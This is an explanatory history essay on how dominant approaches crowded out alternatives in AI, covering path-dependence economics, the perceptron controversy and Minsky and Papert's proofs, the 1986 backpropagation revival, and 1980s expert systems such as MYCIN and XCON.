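# How dominant methods crowded out alternatives in the history of machine learning

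## What it means for one method to crowd out others

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer learns a skill from examples, whereas older AI programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. Both are methods in the broad sense of general ways to build AI systems. Several times since the 1950s, one method has taken most of the field's money, publications and new researchers, leaving the rest to its rivals. A method is crowded out when it loses funding, publication space, people or tools because another has become dominant.

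Neural networks have twice fallen out of favor and recovered. They consist of layers of simple units and learn by changing the strengths of the connections between them. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early version in 1957. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book on what such networks could not do, and the Nobel Committee for Physics, in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), traces a hiatus in funding to that book. Interest revived in the 1980s. It fell again around 2000, according to the MIT News article *Explained*, and many researchers moved to support vector machines, which separate two classes of example with the widest possible margin. Nearly all leading AI systems are now neural networks, and the 2024 prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on them.

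So most of the field twice set aside the method it now depends on. Researchers may have judged it correctly each time on the evidence they had, or the popularity of the rival method may itself have kept them away. Tomaso Poggio, an MIT neuroscientist, told MIT News that scientific ideas are like strains of flu, which come back about every 25 years when a new generation has no immunity. That might explain the timing of a method's return, but it doesn't explain why a method stays dominant. Economists have a more exact explanation, which they developed by studying typewriters and railways.

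### Training and benchmarks

Each unit in a neural network receives numbers from its connections, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on if it exceeds a threshold. Training starts from random weights. The computer then works through examples that people have usually labelled, such as thousands of pictures marked "car" or "house". It keeps adjusting the weights until pictures with the same label give similar outputs, so nobody has to write down what a car looks like. Other machine learning methods adjust different quantities, but they also fit numbers to examples.

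A trained model may have done little more than memorise its training examples, so researchers test it on examples they kept out of training. A benchmark standardises this test with a shared task, a fixed dataset and a score, so that people can rank methods against each other. This practice owes much to speech recognition research. The ranking compares methods in their current state, after different amounts of work have gone into each. A thousand users will have found and fixed more of a method's faults than ten users would, and the scores reflect that difference along with any difference in merit.

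### Path dependence, switching cost and lock-in

Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines path dependence as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, rather than on present conditions alone. His main example is railway gauge. More than half of the world's routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, which the engineer George Stephenson took from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where he had gained his experience. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but each new line had to connect with the existing ones, so Stephenson's gauge spread. David (1985), whose article *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* made the idea of path dependence famous, stresses that the events in the distant past that shape an outcome may include accidents.

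A switching cost is what a person or organisation loses by changing method. Researchers can lose tools, skills and reputation. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) judge this loss to be extremely high in machine learning today. David's history of the typewriter shows why skills matter. By the 1890s manufacturers could change a keyboard's layout cheaply, and some had sold machines with a more sensible one. But typists who had learned to touch-type on QWERTY could not switch easily, so the manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

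Crowding out can lead to lock-in, in which a method stays dominant because so many people already use it, whether or not it is the best available.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how lock-in can happen among people who each choose sensibly. He made the argument in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

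Two technologies, A and B, compete for users. Half the users lean towards A and half towards B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology benefits them more at that moment and then keeps it. The benefit depends on the user's own taste, and it grows with the number of people who have already chosen the same technology, because earlier use has improved it or made it easier to work with. Economists call this effect increasing returns to adoption.

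Suppose a user who leans toward B values technology A at 8 and technology B at 10, and each earlier user of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. With n(A) earlier users of A and n(B) of B, A is worth 8 + 0.5 × n(A) to this user and B is worth 10 + 0.5 × n(B). A is worth more once n(A) − n(B) is greater than 4. In general, this threshold is the gap in taste, here 2, divided by the gain per earlier user, here 0.5. A user who values A at 10 and B at 8 chooses B once B leads by more than four. At a lead of exactly four, both technologies are worth the same to a user who leans toward the trailing one, and we can assume that this user follows their own taste.

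As long as neither technology leads by five, everyone follows taste, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, as if by the toss of a coin. When A's lead reaches five, B-leaning users start to choose A as well. From then on every arrival adds to the lead, and B never gets another user. Ten people, five of each kind, can therefore produce quite different results according to who comes first:

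| Order of arrival | Users of A | Users of B |
|---|---|---|
| Five A-leaning, then five B-leaning | 10 | 0 |
| Alternating | 5 | 5 |
| Five B-leaning, then five A-leaning | 0 | 10 |

If people keep arriving, one side eventually gets the lead of five, after 25 arrivals on average. Each side starts with an even chance of taking the whole market, but if the first three people all happen to lean towards A, A's chance rises to 80 percent. An observer who knew everybody's tastes and every payoff, but not the order of arrival, could predict that there would be a single winner but not which one.

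The result depends on the assumption of increasing returns. If each new user instead lowers the payoff, as when hydroelectric builders run out of good dam sites, people move towards whichever technology is behind, the market settles near an even split, and early accidents have no lasting effect. Arthur's working paper also allows for gains that level off, in which case two technologies can share a market. Where lock-in occurs, a modest subsidy to the losing technology has no effect because it does not close the gap, and a very large one may drive out the winner.

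Neither technology has been better than the other so far, but a second version of the model gives everyone the same tastes and lets the technologies improve at different rates. A gives its first user a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten users, while B starts at only 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. The first person chooses A, and so does the next, with slightly more reason. Nobody ever tries B, although its payoff would have matched A's after 30 users and reached 31 after 90, compared with 19 for A. If payoffs rise in steps of ten users, a hundred users of A receive a total of 1,450, whereas a hundred users of B would have received 1,750. A wins regardless of the order in which people arrive, so luck plays no part. It wins because each person considers only the current payoffs. A research method that performs poorly until it has a great deal of data and computing power is in roughly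 the same position as B.

### The objection of Liebowitz and Margolis

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that much of this happens outside the model. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they pointed out that real people can look ahead and make deals. Someone who knows that B will one day pay 31 can buy the rights to B, pay the first users to adopt it, and recover the money from later users. For the market to stay with A, somebody must know that B is better and yet fail to profit from knowing it, and they regarded these conditions as very restrictive.

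They also distinguish three claims that discussions of path dependence tend to conflate. The first is that an early choice lasts but does no harm. The second is that it lasts and turns out worse than an alternative, though nobody could have known this when the choice was made. They argue that people may regret such a choice, but that it was not inefficient. The third is that it lasts although a better option was known and feasible, either at the time or later. They call this third case remediable and count only it as a mistake. Anyone who alleges such a mistake has to show a workable way of reaching a better outcome in that particular case, with all the costs counted, and not just imagine one.

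Liebowitz and Margolis applied the test to the keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard, paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found those experiments dubious and, as Puffert reports, cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at between 2 and 6 percent at most. An advantage that small would not cover the cost of retraining. The standard keyboard may still be dominant because of history, but it is hard to say that typists are making an error by keeping it.

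Puffert replies that people usually have poor foresight about new technologies, so an outcome can be costly and path-dependent even if nobody could have corrected it. He also gives an example that comes close to passing the test. British railways kept using small, badly braked coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although by one historian's estimate, modern wagons and matching equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the wagons had many owners, who were legally entitled to compensation, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The change came after the state nationalised both the railways and the mines. Puffert concedes that even here nobody has worked out whether the gain would have covered the cost of changing the law sooner.

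The part of the objection about deals applies poorly to research because it needs an owner, and in general nobody owns a scientific method the way a company owns a videotape format. A researcher who spends ten years keeping an unpopular method alive bears the burden, while everyone benefits if the method succeeds. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, draw on economic models in which researchers have strong reasons to join the dominant line of work even when the field would do better to keep an alternative going. A government funder can stand in for the missing owner, but only if its officials and reviewers see the method's promise.

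The point about knowledge applies fully to machine learning. The success of neural networks in the 2010s proves that they had potential, but not that anyone in 1970 could have known this or had a computer on which to realise it. To call their neglect a mistake, a historian needs evidence from the time: the results people already had, the machines they could use, and a fair account of what the rival method could do. Methods that never recovered are even harder to judge. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss the claim that electric cars might have beaten petrol ones if engineers had spent the century improving batteries. They observe that nobody can prove or refute it, because nobody knows what the missing research would have found. The same is true of any abandoned line of AI research. The winning methods are also hard to judge, because their high scores come partly from the extra work that dominance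 brought them.

### How a method keeps its place

In research, the equivalent of Arthur's growing payoff comes through several channels, most plainly funding. According to a history in Communications of the ACM, when AI as a whole went out of fashion after the mid-1980s, grants became harder to get, which reduced the openings for graduate students and postdocs. Established professors mostly stayed where they were. Training and hiring thus suffer along with funding, and they recover more slowly, since a field that stops teaching a method soon has few people able to teach it.

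A method needs hardware and software that suit it. Klinger and colleagues use the computer scientist Sara Hooker's phrase "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds or fails depending on what equipment happens to exist. Chipmakers developed graphics processors for video games, and the chips turned out to suit neural networks. The investment that followed paid for more data and computing infrastructure, which strengthened the method further. Large technology companies also sponsor free software for building neural networks, which makes the method easier for newcomers to adopt.

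The choice of benchmark can favour a dominant method, because a task that suits one method may not test what another does well. Peer review can also favour it, because reviewers learned their standards from the work that already prevails. Arthur had some experience of this with his working paper on lock-in, which went against the economics of its day. According to IIASA, the Austrian institute that had issued the paper, publication took six years and 14 rewrites.

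For any period in which one method dominated AI, we need to find out what won, what lost, what kept the winner dominant, and what ended or weakened its dominance. The third question needs particular care because a method may stay dominant simply by working better than anything else people could have built at the time.

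## How neural networks lost to symbolic AI around 1970

In the late 1950s, researchers were trying to build intelligent machines in two opposed ways. Some built neural networks. Others worked in symbolic AI, writing programs that manipulate explicit symbols, such as logical formulas or descriptions of objects, by rules that people supply. By 1970, symbolic AI had most of the American funding, and neural network research in the United States had nearly stopped. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) traces how this happened, partly through interviews with people on both sides.

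### The perceptron and its learning rule

Rosenblatt called his neural network the perceptron. The first large one, the Mark 1, filled a room at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. It had a "retina" of 400 light sensors. Fixed wires, mostly laid at random, ran from the sensors to 512 association units. Each association unit fired if it received enough signal. Adjustable connections ran from these units to eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Because only this last set of connections could learn, researchers describe the perceptron as a single-layer network.

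To train the perceptron, an operator shows it a picture and compares each response unit's output with the right answer. If the output is right, nothing changes. If the unit doesn't fire when it should, each of its connections that is carrying a signal gets a little stronger, and if it fires when it shouldn't, those connections get a little weaker. The new weight of a connection is the old weight plus η × (t − o) × v, where t is the right output and o the actual one (1 for firing, 0 for not firing), v is 1 if the connection carries a signal and 0 if not, and η is the size of the step.

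Suppose a response unit has a threshold of 0.5 and three incoming connections with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and the learning rate η is 0.2. A picture activates the first and third connections. Their weights total 0.3, so the unit does not fire, although it should. The rule raises the first weight to 0.4 and the third to 0.3 and leaves the second unchanged. The same picture now gives a total of 0.7, so the unit fires.

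A correction for one picture may spoil the answer to another, so training runs through the pictures many times. Rosenblatt showed in 1960 that if any set of weights gives the right answer for every picture, the rule finds such a set after a finite number of steps. Minsky did not believe this at first, and later professed "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for having guessed it. But the theorem puts no useful limit on the training time, and it does not help if the right weights do not exist.

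The public heard about the perceptron in July 1958, when the Office of Naval Research, which funded it, held a press event in Washington. A simulated version learned to tell whether a square lay on the left or the right and got 97 out of 100 correct. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The same perceptron could not have told squares from triangles of similar size placed at random on either side, because it classified images by how far they overlapped on the retina. Olazaran shows that Rosenblatt admitted this limitation in print.

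### Why one layer cannot compute "exclusive or"

"Exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ receives both inputs directly. To compute the function, it must meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Unit should | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | stay silent | 0 < θ |
| 1, 0 | fire | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0, 1 | fire | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1, 1 | stay silent | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

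Adding the two middle conditions shows that w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ. Since θ is positive, the sum is greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no training rule can find any that do.

One extra unit between input and output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit has a threshold of 1.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1, so it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2. It fires when only one input is on, because its total is 1, but not when both are on, because its total is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

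Neural network researchers knew the limits of single-layer networks years before Minsky and Papert's book. J. K. Hawkins illustrated them with exclusive or in a 1961 review, and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a general rule for training the middle layers. The trainer knows what the output should be, but not what each unit in those layers should do, so cannot tell which units to correct after a wrong answer. Rosenblatt listed this as an unsolved problem in 1962. He had sketched a procedure for passing corrections backwards through the network, but had no theory of how well it would perform.

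### What Minsky and Papert proved

A full perceptron can avoid the exclusive-or argument, since an association unit wired to both sensors can act as the hidden unit. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the retina the association units would need to take input from. They thought a perceptron was interesting only if each unit took input from a small part of the picture and the machine combined these local results.

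Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that a perceptron cannot do some tasks if each association unit sees only a few points of the retina. To decide whether the number of lit points is odd or even, at least one unit must see the entire retina. To decide whether a figure is in one piece, the units must see more points as the retina grows, and many hundreds each on a retina of 100 by 100.

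One of their proofs concerns units that each take input from only a small disc of the image. It uses a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that a change at either end joins the pieces, but both changes together leave it in two pieces. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total reaching the response unit simply add. The total must start below the threshold, and either change alone must raise it above. Both changes together then raise it further, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is exclusive or again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs. Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer could do both tasks with a simple program, the second with very little memory.

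Minsky and Papert's proofs did not cover networks with several trainable layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension to such networks would be "sterile", but they called it an important problem to confirm or reject this and acknowledged that someone might yet find a powerful learning theorem.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, answered Minsky and Papert in 1970. He pointed out that people, like perceptrons, cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and that Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert treated the single layer as the finished design, whereas perceptron researchers had regarded it as a "temporary handhold".

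### Where the three groups went

By the time the book came out in 1969, two of the three main American groups had left the field. In 1960, Bernard Widrow of Stanford University and his student Marcian Hoff had published a learning rule that makes larger corrections for larger errors. Widrow told Olazaran that his group repeatedly tried and failed to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Around 1965 he turned to antennas that learn to ignore interference, which needed only a single unit. Other engineers later used the same rule in modems and in devices that cancel echoes on telephone lines.

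Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built the largest machine of the period, Minos, which had 6,600 adjustable weights and was funded by the US Army. By the mid-1960s the money was running out, and they too had failed to train a second layer. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its movements by symbolic reasoning. Rosen recalled that it took up to two years to win over the funders, some of whom disliked perceptrons.

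Only Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons. He worked on one named Tobermory, which was meant to see, hear and speak, and also ran experiments on memory in rats. He continued both projects until he died in a sailing accident in 1971.

The book therefore cannot have caused the first two departures, although its arguments may have contributed. Minsky had been debating Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s and had published objections in 1961, and neural network researchers at the time confirmed to Olazaran that his criticisms had an effect. Still, Widrow and the SRI researchers both strongly emphasized their failure to train more layers.

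### The money

James Fleck estimated, in a figure cited by Olazaran, that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75 percent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. ARPA concentrated this money on MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, where the leaders of symbolic AI worked. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the era's government grants as huge, with little oversight. The money also paid for computers, which few other groups could afford. The SRI group didn't get a digital computer until 1964, four years into the Minos project.

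Rosenblatt depended mainly on the Office of Naval Research for funding. Marvin Denicoff, an official there, remembered that it could offer $40,000 to $50,000 when ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt failed to get money from ARPA because he promised no large practical payoff. The gap may have been smaller than his account suggests. At a tribute after Rosenblatt's death, the head of his division at Cornell said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants until Congress began to demand direct military relevance. Those grants may have included his other projects, and exact figures for the perceptron are hard to find.

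Minsky and Papert were concerned about funding for neural networks. Minsky told Olazaran that researchers were seeking money for bigger machines although, in his view, the work was going nowhere. Marshall Yovits, who had supported Rosenblatt's work while at the Navy, also came to think that building a bigger perceptron with the components then available would have been pointless.

### Olazaran's account and Papert's

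In what Olazaran calls the official history, Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could not progress, and the field was right to abandon neural networks. In a later article, Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own system for allocating resources and its own authorities. The researchers closest to the problem interpreted the results in different ways. Block took the limits of single-layer networks as a reason to study networks with more layers. Widrow thought that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that their theorems hardly mattered to his own work. But symbolic AI had working programs, computers and students, so most people took the same limits as a reason to change method. In 1976, the symbolic AI researchers Newell and Simon cited the resulting absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own.

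Olazaran's account explains well how a theorem about single-layer networks came to be treated as a verdict on all neural networks, but it is weaker on why researchers left the field. He holds that technical superiority cannot explain who wins a controversy, because the controversy itself determines which side counts as superior. This rules out in advance the possibility that symbolic AI won partly because it worked better in 1965. Yet the people he interviewed describe a technical problem they had been unable to solve.

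Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retells the story as a parody of Snow White, in which "Lord DARPA" has the largest coffers in the kingdom and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill the neural sister. He admits to "some hostility" behind the research and to a belief that work on neural networks was wasting money and effort, but denies that they tried to kill the field. He writes that more than half of their book consists of findings in the perceptron's favour, and that its study of particular tasks became a general condemnation because AI researchers were searching for a single universal mechanism. Minsky had sounded prouder in 1981, when he told the New Yorker that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, but "our book put a stop to those". Neural networks became popular again between the two statements, which gave both men a reason to play down their part.

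### Could the computers of the time have trained useful networks?

If no computer of 1970 could have trained a useful network, then the dominance of symbolic AI did little to hold neural networks back, and calling it lock-in makes no sense. Minsky and Papert disagreed about whether the computers were adequate. Papert wrote in 1988 that the networks of the revival ran on small computers and that researchers could easily have run them in 1970. Minsky told Olazaran that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive.

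A researcher in 1970 could have shown that a network with several layers can learn, but probably could not have built one that people would use. In 1986 a network with one hidden unit learned the exclusive-or function after 2,232 presentations of examples. It had about seven adjustable numbers, so training took fewer than 16,000 adjustments, a small job even for a computer of 1970. NETtalk, a network from the same year that learned to pronounce English text, had over 18,000 connections and took about 12 hours to train on a VAX, a minicomputer of a later generation. It was still less accurate than the best hand-written system.

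Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out a way to train neural networks with several layers and took it to Marvin Minsky in 1970 or 1971. By Werbos's account, Minsky told him that it was not promising. Minsky also remembered the idea, and said he had not considered it practical because such methods are slow and tend to get stuck. Werbos's thesis committee also resisted, and in his 1974 thesis he applied the method to political forecasting instead.

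Liebowitz and Margolis count an error as a mistake only if it could have been remedied. By that test, the decline of the mid-1960s was not a mistake, because nobody had a feasible alternative. The 1970s look more like lock-in, because a method existed and small trials were practical, but the people whose approval Werbos needed saw no reason to examine it. In Europe, where symbolic AI was less dominant, neural network research stayed relatively strong, although it moved towards neuroscience and psychology. This suggests that slow computers do not fully explain the American decline.

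### Backpropagation and the revival of 1986

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, the method that revived the field. They replaced the unit's abrupt threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in a weight always makes a small change in the output. The computer runs the network, compares each output unit's value with the correct one, and passes the errors backwards along the connections. A hidden unit's share of the error is the sum of the output units' errors, each multiplied by the weight of the connection to that unit. For example, if a hidden unit is connected with weight 2 to a unit with error 0.1, and with weight −1 to a unit with error 0.05, its share is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The computer multiplies this share by the slope of the hidden unit's curve, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the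 total error. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, backpropagation has no guarantee of success, because it can settle on weights that no small change improves even though much better ones exist. Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that this rarely happened in practice.

Minsky and Papert objected again in 1988. A network had needed 45,200 presentations to learn whether an odd or even number of its four inputs were on, and they doubted that the method would work on large problems. This time they deterred few people. Symbolic AI had by then produced commercial expert systems but still had trouble with perception, and physicists were moving into neural networks. By one count that Olazaran cites, the neural network research community grew from 200 to 1,200 people between 1986 and 1988.

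Widrow heard about a neural network meeting in Utah in 1986 and went. When a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, Widrow introduced himself, since nobody in the room knew him. Rumelhart and his colleagues had derived backpropagation as a generalisation of the rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960.

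## Expert systems in the 1980s

Expert systems, which apply if-then rules taken from human specialists, gave symbolic AI its first large commercial market. Earlier symbolic programs had relied on general search methods and contained little knowledge of any one subject. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University argued that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains, and his laboratory built several programs on that principle. Companies adopted the approach around 1980. By 1990 it had lost most of its standing among researchers, though many companies still used it.

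### How MYCIN reasoned

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, and the inference engine is the program that selects which rule to apply next. In principle, people can add a rule to the knowledge base without changing the inference engine.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the project's papers, and Newell's foreword calls MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems".

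Shortliffe (1976) explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that the inference engine worked backwards from a goal. The first rule it tried recommended treatment if the patient had an organism that required therapy. To find out whether the patient had one, the engine searched for rules that could establish this and found one under which any organism associated with significant disease required therapy. It then had to determine whether this organism was significant. Under another rule, an organism was probably significant if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could establish where the sample came from, so the program prompted the doctor for this information.

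If the doctor answered that the sample came from the blood, the engine went back up the chain of rules. Blood is normally sterile, so the organism was probably significant and therefore required therapy. The engine identified the organism and chose a drug in the same way. Programmers call this method backward chaining. If the doctor questioned a recommendation, the program could display the rules that had led to it.

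### How MYCIN combined evidence

The doctors who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so the team gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). For example, one rule assigns an organism to the family Enterobacteriaceae, with certainty 0.8, if it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic. If those three facts have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the program multiplies the lowest, 0.6, by the rule's 0.8, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.48.

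Two rules often supported the same conclusion. If their certainties were X and Y, the program combined them as X + Y × (1 − X). Rules with certainties of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, gave 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8, so the second rule added half of the difference between 0.6 and 1. A third rule of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9. The order of the rules did not affect the result.

At first, a single contrary rule could stop MYCIN from treating a conclusion as known, even when eight or nine rules supported it. The supporting rules could bring the conclusion to 0.999, but the program subtracted the evidence against it, so a contrary rule of 0.8 left 0.199, just below the threshold of 0.2. Around 1977 the team began dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two numbers, which in this case gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99.

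The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors turned out to have little effect on the treatment it recommended. The chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a 1979 experiment in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper ran ten meningitis cases through the system with coarser factors. Even when they converted every factor to 0, 0.5 or 1 (or the negative equivalents), the recommended treatment stayed the same in seven cases. The list of suspected organisms changed in nine, but one drug often works against many organisms, so the treatment could stay the same.

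### The evidence for MYCIN and XCON

A blinded trial had already used the same ten cases. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a doctor who did not know MYCIN's meningitis rules selected difficult cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the ten for each case came from a computer.

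The raters judged 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, which only four of the other nine prescribers did. But the best Stanford specialist scored 62.5 percent, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, and the trial included only ten cases. The doctors also had to work from a written summary without seeing the patient, which favored the computer. The trial is good evidence that MYCIN advised at a specialist's level on this task, but weak evidence that it did better. Doctors never adopted MYCIN for routine care.

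XCON was an expert system used in a factory. Customers of Digital Equipment Corporation chose the parts of their computers from a long list, and a typical machine had about 90 components. Some orders combined incompatible parts, and others left out something essential. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that technical editors checked each order by hand and that many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote XCON, first called R1, which Digital received in 1980. It used forward chaining, starting from the order and applying whichever rules fitted, step by step, until it had a complete plan for the machine.

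According to lecture notes from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was estimated to save Digital $25 million a year. The savings are much harder to assess than the MYCIN result because they depend on a guess about what Digital would have spent without the program, and few people checked such guesses. In *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use*, Sviokla (1989) found hardly any research on what expert systems did for the firms that used them. Still, Digital relied on XCON every day and kept paying to extend it, which is reasonable evidence that it was useful.

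### Governments, start-ups and Lisp machines

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that would reason by logic and, eventually, understand ordinary language. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) describes renewed Western interest in AI as partly a reaction to this project. In 1983 DARPA, the former ARPA, started its Strategic Computing programme, which funded a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning naval battles. Expert systems were to do much of the reasoning in these projects. The programme also funded new chips and speech recognition, so not all of the money supported rule-based methods.

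According to a standard textbook, nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group and was using or investigating expert systems. The Software Memories blog post *AI memories* names Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group as the leading start-ups. Much of the business was in shells, which are expert systems without the rules. They were modeled on EMYCIN, which kept MYCIN's inference engine but dropped its medical knowledge so that customers could add rules about another subject.

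A shell also passed on its designers' early choices. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote an internal memo on the weaknesses of certainty factors and five alternatives to them. The team never built the one he favoured, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already making good decisions. EMYCIN then carried certainty factors into other fields, and they became the standard way for rule-based systems to handle uncertainty. In this small case of path dependence, a method that had worked well enough in a field where one drug treats many infections spread to fields where nobody had shown that its errors were harmless.

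Much of this software ran on special hardware. Lisp, still the usual language of symbolic AI, was slow on ordinary computers because Lisp programs constantly check data types and reclaim unused memory as they run. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, sold workstations that did some of this work in their circuits. Companies that had bought these machines had a reason to keep using them.

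Expert systems also needed people trained to build and maintain them. Feigenbaum coined the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of turning a specialist's knowledge into rules, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, another chapter of the 1984 book. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON. The company then set up a training programme with a 14-week course, taught partly by university researchers, and a nine-month apprenticeship. People who had spent a year learning this work had good reason to look for problems that rules could solve.

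### What received less attention

In the early 1980s, learning from data, reasoning with probabilities, and neural networks received less money and publicity than expert systems. The evidence that expert systems crowded them out is stronger for some of these approaches than for others.

The claim that expert systems crowded out alternatives is weakest for learning from data, because the builders of expert systems badly wanted programs that could produce rules. In the late 1970s the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan developed ID3, a program that learns decision trees, after the British AI researcher Donald Michie set him a problem about chess endgames. ID3 starts with examples that people have already classified. It picks the question whose answers best separate the classes, splits the examples by their answers, and repeats the process within each group. Suppose four of eight patients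 have an infection. A question that separates them from the four healthy patients removes all the uncertainty about who is infected, while one that leaves two of each in both groups removes none. Each path through the finished tree can be read as an if-then rule, so expert systems gave this kind of machine learning a practical use and some of its first customers.

There is a stronger case that probability was neglected. Medical programs of the early 1970s had used a simple version of probability theory that assumed, among other things, that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that the symptoms were independent once the disease was known. Certainty factors were meant to avoid these assumptions, but Heckerman shows in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that they often require even stronger assumptions. If radio, television and a newspaper all report a disaster, and each report supports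 it with certainty 0.5, the formula for combining them gives 0.875, even if all three copied the same source.

His other main example is a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. One rule leads from a radio report to an earthquake (0.9998), another from the earthquake to the alarm (0.95), and a third from the alarm to a burglary (0.99). Multiplying these numbers gives 0.94, so a report of an earthquake leads the program to rate a burglary as almost certain. A person would think a burglary less likely after hearing the report, since the earthquake explains the alarm.

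A belief network handles this correctly. It is a diagram of which events influence which, with probabilities attached, and the computer applies the laws of probability to the whole diagram. Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have an independent 1 percent chance of happening on a given night, and the alarm sounds if either happens and at no other time. The chance that it sounds is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199. Once it has sounded, the chance of a burglary is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 50 percent. If the owner then learns for certain that there was an earthquake, the chance of a burglary drops back to 1 percent.

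Several people invented versions of this idea independently, the first in 1921, but it attracted wide attention in AI only in the late 1980s. Much of the work came from inside the expert systems community. Heckerman was building medical expert systems, and PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration that SRI researchers developed in the 1970s, already used a form of probability.

Neural networks had lost their funding before expert systems existed, and they revived while the expert systems boom was still on. By one estimate, publications on neural networks increased tenfold between 1980 and 1990. Expert systems may have slowed the revival in the first half of the decade, but they did not prevent it.

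### The cost of rules

Builders of expert systems soon ran into what they called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the slow and expensive work of getting rules out of specialists. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes knowledge engineers working alongside experts to build the knowledge base. Experts often cannot say how they reach a judgement, and the form of the rules made their knowledge harder to record. Heckerman points out that doctors find it easiest to say how likely a disease is to cause a symptom. Most of MYCIN's rules, however, had to run from the symptom to the disease.

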